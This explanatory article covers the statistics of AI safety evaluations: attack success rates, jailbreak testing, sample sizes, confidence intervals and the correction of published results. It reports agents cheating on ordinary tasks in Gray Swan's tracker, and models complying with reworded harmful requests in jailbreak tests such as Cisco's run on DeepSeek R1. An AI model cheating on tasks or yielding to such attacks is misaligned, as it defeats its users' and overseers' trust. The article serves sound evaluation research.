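# Sample sizes in AI safety evaluation and the correction of published results

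## What a safety evaluation reports and what it means to correct it

A safety evaluation of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) tests whether the model will do something its developer trained it to refuse. Testers send the model harmful requests, often reworded to get past its safeguards, and count how often it complies. Such rewording is called a jailbreak or, more generally, an attack. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which the model's response counts as a success for the attacker. Developers use ASRs to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers use them to argue that one attack or defence works better than another.

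Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the commonly used test sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, each a single harmful request. Papers often test only part of a set, in one case just 40 prompts. Results based on so few prompts change when someone repeats the test. They also change for reasons unrelated to the number of prompts, and following one team as it produces one number helps to tell these reasons apart.

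### One evaluation from start to finish

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights, on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used a subset that leaves out near-duplicates. They sent each request 100 times in its original wording, with no jailbreak. This produced 5,000 responses, each counted as one attempt.

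Asking the same thing 100 times is useful only because the answers vary. A language model writes by picking one word fragment after another from a list of weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The team used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests together, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

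A judge then determines which responses count as successes for the attacker. The judge can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Nguyen and colleagues report results from two judges for this experiment. The first is a keyword rule that counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows written instructions to check whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. A combined score above 0.5 counts as a success.

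The last step turns 100 verdicts per prompt into one. The usual rule counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its responses passes. With *n* prompts and at most *K* attempts per prompt,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for at least one } t\le K\,\right]$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th prompt, *y<sub>it</sub>* is the model's response to it on attempt *t*, and *J* equals 1 when the judge labels that response a success. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

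The result was an ASR of 100% under the keyword rule and 50% under Qwen3. In the paper's main benchmark, before any repeated sampling, the same 50 unaltered requests had scored 0% on Llama 2 under both judges. So the same model and the same requests can yield 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on how often the testers ask and who grades the answers. (Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which a list of refusal phrases has no way of catching.)

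The number of attempts does a lot of the work here. If a prompt has a fixed probability *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 392. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a paper that allowed its own method 392 responses per prompt, gave a rival method one, and concluded that its own was more effective. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

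Some evaluations count unsafe responses, while others count prompts. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight models on 264 prompts, first unaltered and then under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% of the total. Repeating the prompts more often does not by itself push this percentage toward 100%, so it is not directly comparable to a best-of-100 ASR.

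### Three ways for the number to be off

A small invented example shows where the errors arise. A test tries each of 20 prompts once, and six attempts succeed, for an ASR of 30%. Suppose the model would always refuse 12 of the prompts, always comply with four, and comply half the time with the other four.

Each of those four prompts has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the testers run the same 20 prompts again, they can get anywhere from four to eight successes, an ASR of 20% to 40%, and the chance of getting exactly six is three in eight. The two runs can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the model can respond differently to the same prompt.

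The 20 prompts are also a sample from the much larger set of harmful requests that people could send. Suppose that set has the same mix as the test: 60% always refused, 20% always answered, and 20% answered half the time. If other teams each sampled 20 prompts of their own, their results would vary with both the prompts they drew and the model's responses to the unpredictable ones. About one team in nine would report that the model answered 15% or less of the prompts, and about one in nine would report 45% or more. More attempts per prompt would average out the variation in the model's responses, but would not reduce the variation from the choice of prompts.

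Whether chance in the selection of test questions counts as an error depends on the claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The general accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in general. In the same way, "this model complies with 30% of these 20 prompts" is a much narrower claim than "this model complies with 30% of requests like these". Safety papers tend to measure compliance on a fixed set of prompts in order to estimate compliance on similar requests.

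The judge's errors also affect the result. Suppose six of the 20 responses were harmful, and the judge missed one of them and wrongly flagged three of the 14 harmless ones. The reported result would be eight successes, or 40%, when the true rate was 30%. More data would not correct this, because with the same error rates on 20,000 prompts, the result would still be near 40%.

Real judges can be much further apart than that. One attack in the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the keyword rule and in four of 150 (2.7%) under Qwen3. The team read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request in English, which neither refuses the request nor helps the attacker. The judge with the lower score is not necessarily right, however. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between judges does not establish which one is wrong,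 and that settling this takes independent labels for individual responses. Maple and colleagues collected human labels and found that language-model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. They also left one of their twelve attacks out of the quantitative results because of a limitation in the evaluator.

### Estimates, intervals, p-values and power

The 30% from the invented test is an estimate, which is a number computed from data to stand in for one that nobody can observe directly. Here, the unobserved number is the rate at which the model would comply across all such requests. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with another imaginary drug trial, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. More of the patients on the new treatment certainly survived, but a doctor wants to know whether future patients will do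 better on it too, and the two percentages are only evidence about that.

A confidence interval is a range that indicates how far off the estimate might be. The method used to compute it gives a range containing the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For six successes in 20 prompts, a standard exact method gives a range from 12% to 54%. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate 41.7% to 58.3%. Both calculations assume that the prompts were drawn at random and that the judge is correct, so even a narrow interval can be wrong if the grading is bad.

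Suppose the testers give a second model 20 prompts of its own and it complies with 12 of them, twice as many as the first model. The p-value is the probability that a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the two models really had the same rate. Here it is about 0.11, or one in nine, by Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this doubling of the ASR is not significant at this sample size. That doesn't show that the models are equally safe. It also doesn't mean there is an 11% chance that they are, which is probably the most common misreading of a p-value.

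Statistical power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a real one exists. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, a test with 20 prompts per model has a power of only about a third. Researchers usually plan for 80%. When power is as low as a third, a result of "no significant difference" provides almost no information, because the test would probably have missed even a large difference. Many safety papers skip these calculations. Nguyen and colleagues at least state explicitly that they do not claim statistical significance for the differences they report.

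### Where results appear and how they get revised

Safety results appear in several kinds of publication. Many first appear as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review or without it. Some go on to a conference or, less often, a journal. AI companies publish their own figures in blog posts and in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. Leaderboards rank models by score, and their rankings may change without any accompanying text.

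Of the places where safety evaluations are published, only journals and some conference proceedings have an editor or publisher who can attach a notice to a finished paper. The company that wrote a system card decides alone whether to change a figure in it and whether to mention the change. On a leaderboard, an old score can disappear when a new one replaces it.

The terms for revising published results come mostly from journals and apply only loosely to the rest of the field. A correction is a public change to a published result that does not retract the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, updated its guidance in 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes the guidance in a decision chart, under which a correction is appropriate for a small error that does not affect the underlying conclusions and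 has no link to misconduct.

A new version of a paper may or may not contain a correction. On arXiv, the preprint server that carries most AI research, authors can replace a paper while the older versions stay public. According to the server's help page *Submission Version Availability*, authors can either append errata or fix the errors within the text. A reader of version 3 may therefore have to compare it with version 1 to find out that an ASR changed.

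Authors who no longer want readers to use their paper can withdraw it. *Withdrawing an article*, also from arXiv's help pages, explains that withdrawal creates a new version that displays the reason and offers no download, while the full texts of earlier versions remain available. Withdrawal is for serious problems, and arXiv does not accept it as a way to update a paper. *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), from the biology preprint server bioRxiv, gives the example of authors who "can no longer stand by their previous conclusions".

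A retraction is a public statement that readers should no longer rely on a published work or finding. Journals publish it as a separate notice, and an editor can issue one against the authors' wishes. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from a US standards body for publishing and libraries, uses a definition that covers honest error and naïve mistakes as well as misconduct, although many people take the word as an accusation of fraud. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which summarises a report by the US science academies, also recommends that correction become a normal, destigmatised part of research and that editors assess whether a paper is reliable separately from any inquiry into who is to blame.

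### What can change in a result

Many published results need no revision when a later run gives a different number. If a second run of the invented test gives 20% where the first gave 30%, the first team has nothing to correct, provided the interval it reported accurately reflected the uncertainty. A revision is needed when the published claim was wrong, and some errors do much more damage than others.

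The mildest correction changes the size of a result. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several defensible set-ups, varying details such as numerical precision and the template that wraps each prompt. In the set-ups that kept a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's request), the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%. A paper that reported 85% when the correct figure was 71% would deserve a correction, but its readers would still have been right to conclude that the attack usually works.

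A change in the direction of a result overturns its conclusion. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first found one attack, "rewriting", 32 percentage points ahead of another, "DeepInception". They then adjusted both so that each could produce at most five responses per prompt, and rewriting fell 50 points behind. The adjustment also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the response limit. Anyone who had chosen an attack for safety testing based on the first ranking would have chosen the weaker one under the second set of rules.

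In the remaining case, the measurement is invalid because the number does not measure what the paper says it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study with 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study had reported that attacks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited political activities. They read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The 80% figure may well be an accurate count of how often the models answered, in which case an erratum would have no number to correct, but it is poor evidence that the models did anything they were supposed to refuse.

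## How far an attack success rate can be off when few prompts are tested

The error from the choice of prompts is the easiest to calculate of the errors in the invented 20-prompt test. If the testers drew the prompts independently at random and the judge makes no mistakes, the likely size of this error depends only on the number of prompts and the success rate. An ASR from 50 prompts can then easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. Real evaluations rarely meet both conditions, so their error is usually larger.

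### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose the testers send *n* prompts, once each, and let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let *p* be the true success rate across all the requests of interest. Each *X<sub>i</sub>* then has mean *p*. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of *X<sub>i</sub>*² is also *p*, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

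Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of successes has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The ASR is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest when *p* is 50%, where it is 15.8 percentage points with 10 prompts, 7.1 with 50, 5.0 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Twenty prompts with five attempts each do not count as 100 prompts.

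The true rate *p* is unknown, so the textbook method uses the measured rate, *p̂*, in its place and gives the 95% confidence interval as *p̂* ± 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent measurements follows a nearly normal distribution, or bell curve. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report the standard error and the number of questions next to every evaluation score.

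### Where the textbook interval fails

If all 50 attempts in a test succeed, *p̂* is 1, the standard error is zero, and the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 50 prompts cannot establish that a model never refuses. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, redraws the data at random many times to see how much the average moves. It has the same defect, because any redraw from 50 successes is 50 successes.

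The textbook interval can also include impossible values. One success in 20 gives a range from −4.6% to 14.6%. With 50 prompts, this happens for every ASR below about 7% or above about 93%, except at exactly 0% and 100%, where the interval has zero width.

The textbook 95% interval also misses the true rate too often, which is harder to notice. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests and many teams each test it on 20 prompts. About 36% of the teams will see no successes and compute an interval from 0% to 0%. Only 64% of the teams will get an interval that contains the true 5%, when 95% should.

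Two much older remedies exist. Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, drops the step of putting *p̂* in place of *p* in the standard error. It includes every candidate rate *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in *p*, with the solutions

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

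The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does not use the normal distribution. For *k* successes, its lower end is the success rate at which *k* or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If all *n* attempts succeed, the lower end is the solution of *p<sup>n</sup>* = 0.025, which is 92.9% for 50 prompts.

In the example of the model that complies 5% of the time, the Wilson interval contains the true rate for 92% of the teams and the Clopper-Pearson interval for 98%. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but its intervals are wider. Wilson coverage is close to 95% on average but can be somewhat lower for particular rates. The table gives Wilson intervals. Ten or 50 prompts cannot produce exactly 5%, so those rows round the number of successful attacks up to the next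 whole number.

| Prompts | About 5% observed | 50% observed | 100% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8–40.4% (1 of 10) | 23.7–76.3% | 72.2–100% |
| 20 | 0.9–23.6% | 29.9–70.1% | 83.9–100% |
| 50 | 2.1–16.2% (3 of 50) | 36.6–63.4% | 92.9–100% |
| 100 | 2.2–11.2% | 40.4–59.6% | 96.3–100% |
| 200 | 2.7–9.0% | 43.1–56.9% | 98.1–100% |
| 500 | 3.4–7.3% | 45.6–54.4% | 99.2–100% |
| 1,000 | 3.8–6.5% | 46.9–53.1% | 99.6–100% |

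Intervals are narrower in absolute terms near 0% and 100%, but low rates can still be very uncertain in relative terms. Five successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of 2% or 11%. A fivefold difference in how often a model complies may matter a lot to a developer deciding whether to release it.

### How much the choice of interval matters

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to measure how often each method's interval misses the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than their stated confidence, while Wilson intervals stayed close to theirs even in small tests.

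The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The shortfall is largest near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. For a true rate of 2% and 100 prompts, the formula gives a coverage of only about 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each true rate is before the test. Their prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After *k* successes in *n* prompts, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, and its middle 95% is called a credible interval. Given this prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

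One objection to the Bayesian approach is that someone has to choose the prior. Bowyer and colleagues reran their simulations with models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, but kept the neutral prior in the analysis. Coverage was generally at least as high as with the textbook method. For a simple ASR, the choice between Wilson and Bayes hardly matters. The Bayesian approach is more useful for complicated designs that have no ready-made formula.

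They name no sample size at which the textbook interval becomes safe, because the answer depends on the true rate. Miller recommends the textbook interval for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for thousands of them, so the dispute is mainly about tests with tens or hundreds of questions, which include most safety test sets. A Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use a weaker method for tests of that size.

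### DeepSeek R1 on 50 prompts

In early 2025, researchers from the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran an automated attack on each one. They judged the responses using automatic refusal detection and some human checking. R1 failed on all 50. Fortune (2025) reported an attack success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview in the same test, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

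With 50 prompts per model, those percentages correspond to 50, 13 and 18 successes. The Wilson intervals are 93% to 100% for R1, 16% to 40% for o1-preview and 24% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance in which prompts the team drew. Combining the two Wilson intervals puts it between 59 and 84 points. The individual rates are much less certain. The attack might work against o1-preview on as few as one request in six or as many as two in five. The test also gives no good reason to rank o1-preview above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since two equally vulnerable models would differ by ten points or more about a third of the time.

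Even R1's 100% attack success rate could be several points too high. If the attack would have failed on 26 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, a random draw of 50 would still have missed all 26 about 3% of the time. Cisco could have settled this by running all 400 prompts, which would presumably have cost less than $400, since the whole assessment cost less than $50.

None of these intervals covers other attacks or later models. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98% to 100% against the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so R1's result, at least, does not look isolated. Cisco's own Conley and Chang (2026) have since warned in *Proprietary Problems* that an ASR from single-message attacks may not be enough for safety decisions, because the models rank differently in longer conversations.

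### Public test sets and the subsets that papers use

Cisco's choice of 50 prompts was ordinary for the field. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 50, 100 and 159 prompts, as well as the one with only 40. They also list the sizes of the common public test sets: 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, 400 in HarmBench, 313 in StrongREJECT and 100 in JBB-Behaviors. For an ASR of 50%, the full sets would give margins of error of about 4, 5, 6 and 10 points.

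Teams usually test fewer prompts because they have limited computing power, want to focus on harder requests, or have removed badly written ones. Many papers describe the selection poorly or not at all. If two teams each draw 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, they will have only about six in common on average, so their results will differ partly because they tested different prompts. If a team picks the prompts by hand, the standard error formula does not apply, and it cannot estimate how much a selection of hard prompts will lower the ASR.

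In a 2024 paper, OpenAI reported that its o1 model both refused more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues used this paper to show how a limited sample can affect a headline claim. They estimated the counts by measuring pixels in a published chart. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 harmful prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247, a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.004). On the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, a difference that is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.12).

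The two public test sets supported only half of the claim. Beyer and colleagues add that the paper's overall finding still holds, because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers with only the public sets cannot make up for a small sample this way.

They also give two reasons for using small samples. One widely used automated attack takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt, so testing it on hundreds of prompts is expensive for a university group. A small set can also be enough when the effect is large, as with R1 and o1-preview. But they argue that when a subset is undocumented, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the earlier methods on new prompts. They would prefer that everyone use the full set or, where that is too expensive, the same fixed subset.

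### Prompts that resemble each other

A large set of prompts can provide less information than its size suggests if many of the prompts are similar. HarmfulQA, one of the larger public sets, has 1,920 prompts, but Beyer and colleagues note that it is highly repetitive. For example, about 20 of its prompts ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse many of the others, so the 20 responses are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

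The correction for this comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people in one household is less informative than interviewing one person in each of ten households. Suppose the *n* prompts fall into groups of *m*, and the results of any two prompts in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the total then includes, besides *p*(1 − *p*) for each prompt, an extra *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m* − 1 others in its group. The variance of the ASR becomes

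$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would be equally informative. For 100 prompts made of ten scenarios with ten paraphrases each, the effective sample size ranges from 100 when *ρ* is 0 to ten when *ρ* is 1. When *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 18, which at an ASR of 50% raises the standard error from 5.0 to 11.7 percentage points.

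Groups are seldom the same size in practice, and *ρ* is not known in advance. Miller's clustered standard error estimates the correlation directly from the results:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{i<j}d_{g,i}\,d_{g,j}}$$

*d<sub>g,i</sub>* is the score on prompt *i* in group *g* minus the average score on all prompts. The sum includes each pair of prompts in the same group once. A pair adds a positive amount if both scores are above average or both are below, and a negative amount if one is above and the other below.

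Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. Clustering raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and tripled it from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding about eight-ninths of the questions.

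The clustered formula works poorly with only a few groups, because it must estimate the variation between groups from those few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of having few groups on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a maths problem from each template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary intervals were equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

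A bootstrap that resamples whole templates, which serves the same purpose as Miller's formula, restored coverage to only 85%. Qiu got better results by estimating *ρ* beforehand from other questions, which gave 0.74, and then widening the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

The correlation can also be small. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu estimated *ρ* at only 0.037, and 40 tasks from two projects were still about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random. Paraphrases of a harmful request are presumably closer to the maths templates than to the coding tasks, but that is a guess. A team can estimate *ρ* from earlier results on the same test set.

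### A tracker with 25 scenarios

The same reasoning applies to safety measures other than the ASR. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and says Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times.

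If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The scores of 1.1% and 18.6% are not multiples of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have several variants. The exact number of runs matters less than it would if the runs were independent, because they are grouped by scenario. If an agent always behaved the same way within a scenario, the effective sample size would be 25 regardless of the number of runs.

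In that worst case, Gemini 3.8 Flash's interval would be 43% to 79% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 8% to 38%. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the two models would probably appear again with a different set of 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% would correspond to cheating in two of the 25 scenarios, with an interval of 2% to 25%, and its ranking relative to Hydrogen is much less certain. The intervals are narrower if runs within a scenario are less alike than the worst case assumes.

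The order of the top two models could easily change with a different set of scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score exactly 0.8%. Replacing one of those 24 with a second scenario in which it cheated that often would double its score to 1.6%, which is worse than Sol's 1.1%. Astra cheated slightly less often than Sol on these 25 scenarios, but that is weak evidence about how the two would compare on other tasks.

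Gray Swan also runs public competitions, where messages are grouped by participant. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards with 2.8% of them. If every message were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.01 percentage points. But participants reuse what works for them, and only 1,179 ever succeeded. Counting each participant as one observation, and assuming they all sent the same number of messages, gives a margin of about 0.5 percentage points, which is still precise because thousands of people took part.

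## How much the result changes when the same prompt is asked again

A model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply with the same request, worded identically, on the next. In a test with one attempt per prompt, this variation adds to the error from the choice of prompts. If testers make several attempts per prompt, they also have to decide what counts as a success, and that decision can change the attack success rate (ASR) much more than chance does.

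### Why the answers differ

To apply a temperature *T*, the software raises the probability of each possible next word fragment to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 the refusal has a probability of 90% and the compliant opening 10%. At 0.7 the compliant opening has a probability of about 4%, and at 0.3 less than 0.1%. At zero the software always takes the likeliest fragment (greedy decoding). The opening matters a lot, because refusal depends mostly on the first few fragments of a reply, according to research cited by Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

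When the temperature setting is above zero, a random-number generator, starting from a number called the seed, is used to choose each token (a fragment of text). Even with the same seed and settings, the reply often changes. Computers round at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a server that handles many requests in one batch may change the order from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

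Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at a temperature of zero. The replies matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Kaya regenerated 100 replies with each of two small models on a single Apple computer and got the same text every time. So greedy decoding can be fully repeatable, but someone who tests a model through a company's servers can't count on it.

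### Larsen's 70,080 responses

Two responses to the same prompt can be worded differently and still receive the same verdict. To measure how often the verdict changes, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

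Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The table gives this share for the five responses at each temperature and for all 20 together.

| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
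| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because it covers more responses. A single odd label counts as a change, so a prompt that gets an unusual label 5% of the time will show a change in 23% of five-response tests and 64% of 20-response tests. These shares are comparable only between studies with the same number of responses per prompt. Larsen also applied a stricter criterion, that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, and found that 7% to 12% of prompts met it.

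Some of the changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. The average share across the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. A few changes come from the judge, which sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm were among the most stable, so a test set's stability depends heavily on its topics.

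### What agreement with the majority measures

Larsen then tested how well a single response predicts the label that most responses to the same prompt receive. For Llama 3.1 8B, graded by a larger Llama model, one response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. At a fixed temperature, one response matched the majority label across five seeds 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen concludes that single-attempt tests are unreliable and recommends at least three attempts per prompt.

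These percentages are slightly inflated, because each response is part of the majority it has to match. When a fair coin is tossed five times, any given toss matches the majority 69% of the time on average. With 20 tosses, the average is 59%. Chance agreement is therefore higher for the five-seed figures than for the 20-response figure. When all the responses are used, agreement reaches 100% by construction, as Larsen points out, so that figure can't show whether 20 responses are enough.

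More seriously, the majority label is the wrong target for an ASR. Suppose a model complies with each of 100 prompts 40% of the time. One attempt per prompt gives an ASR of 40% on average, which is the correct success rate per attempt. A majority vote over many attempts, used as the "ground truth", labels all 100 prompts as refusals and gives an ASR of 0%, which hides the model's compliance.

Wrong labels on single prompts also cancel out to a large extent. If a prompt gets a minority label with probability *e*, its success or failure has a variance of at most *e*(1 − *e*), which is less than *e*. Larsen's single responses missed the majority 7.5% of the time, so the average variance is at most about 0.075. Over 876 prompts, that gives a standard error of at most

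$$\sqrt{0.075/876}\approx 0.9\ \text{percentage points}$$

for the variation between runs on the same prompts. With 50 prompts it could be as much as four points, which is no longer negligible.

Kaya's measurements also show changes in individual labels largely cancelling out in the overall rate. Under a prefilling attack, two runs of the same model disagreed on 15.1% of 562 prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and on 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. If the disagreements go in random directions, the two runs' attack success rates would typically differ by only about two points, even at the higher figure. Kaya also compared three models with copies that store each weight in about 8 bits instead of 16. The labels changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the overall attack success rates changed by 1.2 points or less.

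Larsen's full 7.5% matters to anyone who uses the labels one by one, such as a developer collecting the prompts that failed to fix them, but it is a poor guide to the error of the overall ASR.

### How the number of attempts changes the ASR

In the invented test of 20 prompts, four always succeeded, four succeeded half the time and the rest never did, so the average success rate per attempt is 30%. If the testers make ten attempts per prompt, the same model's attack success rate is almost exactly 40% when they count prompts that succeed at least once, and almost exactly 20% when they count only prompts that succeed all ten times.

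When prompts differ in their success rates *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected ASR with up to *K* attempts is the average of the single-prompt formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup> overestimates the ASR for any *K* above 1 unless all the prompts are equally vulnerable, because each additional attempt on the same prompt adds less than the one before. For an average success rate of 10%, the formula gives an ASR of 65% with ten attempts. This is correct if every prompt succeeds 10% of the time, but if one prompt in ten always succeeds and the others never do, the ASR stays at 10% however many attempts are made.

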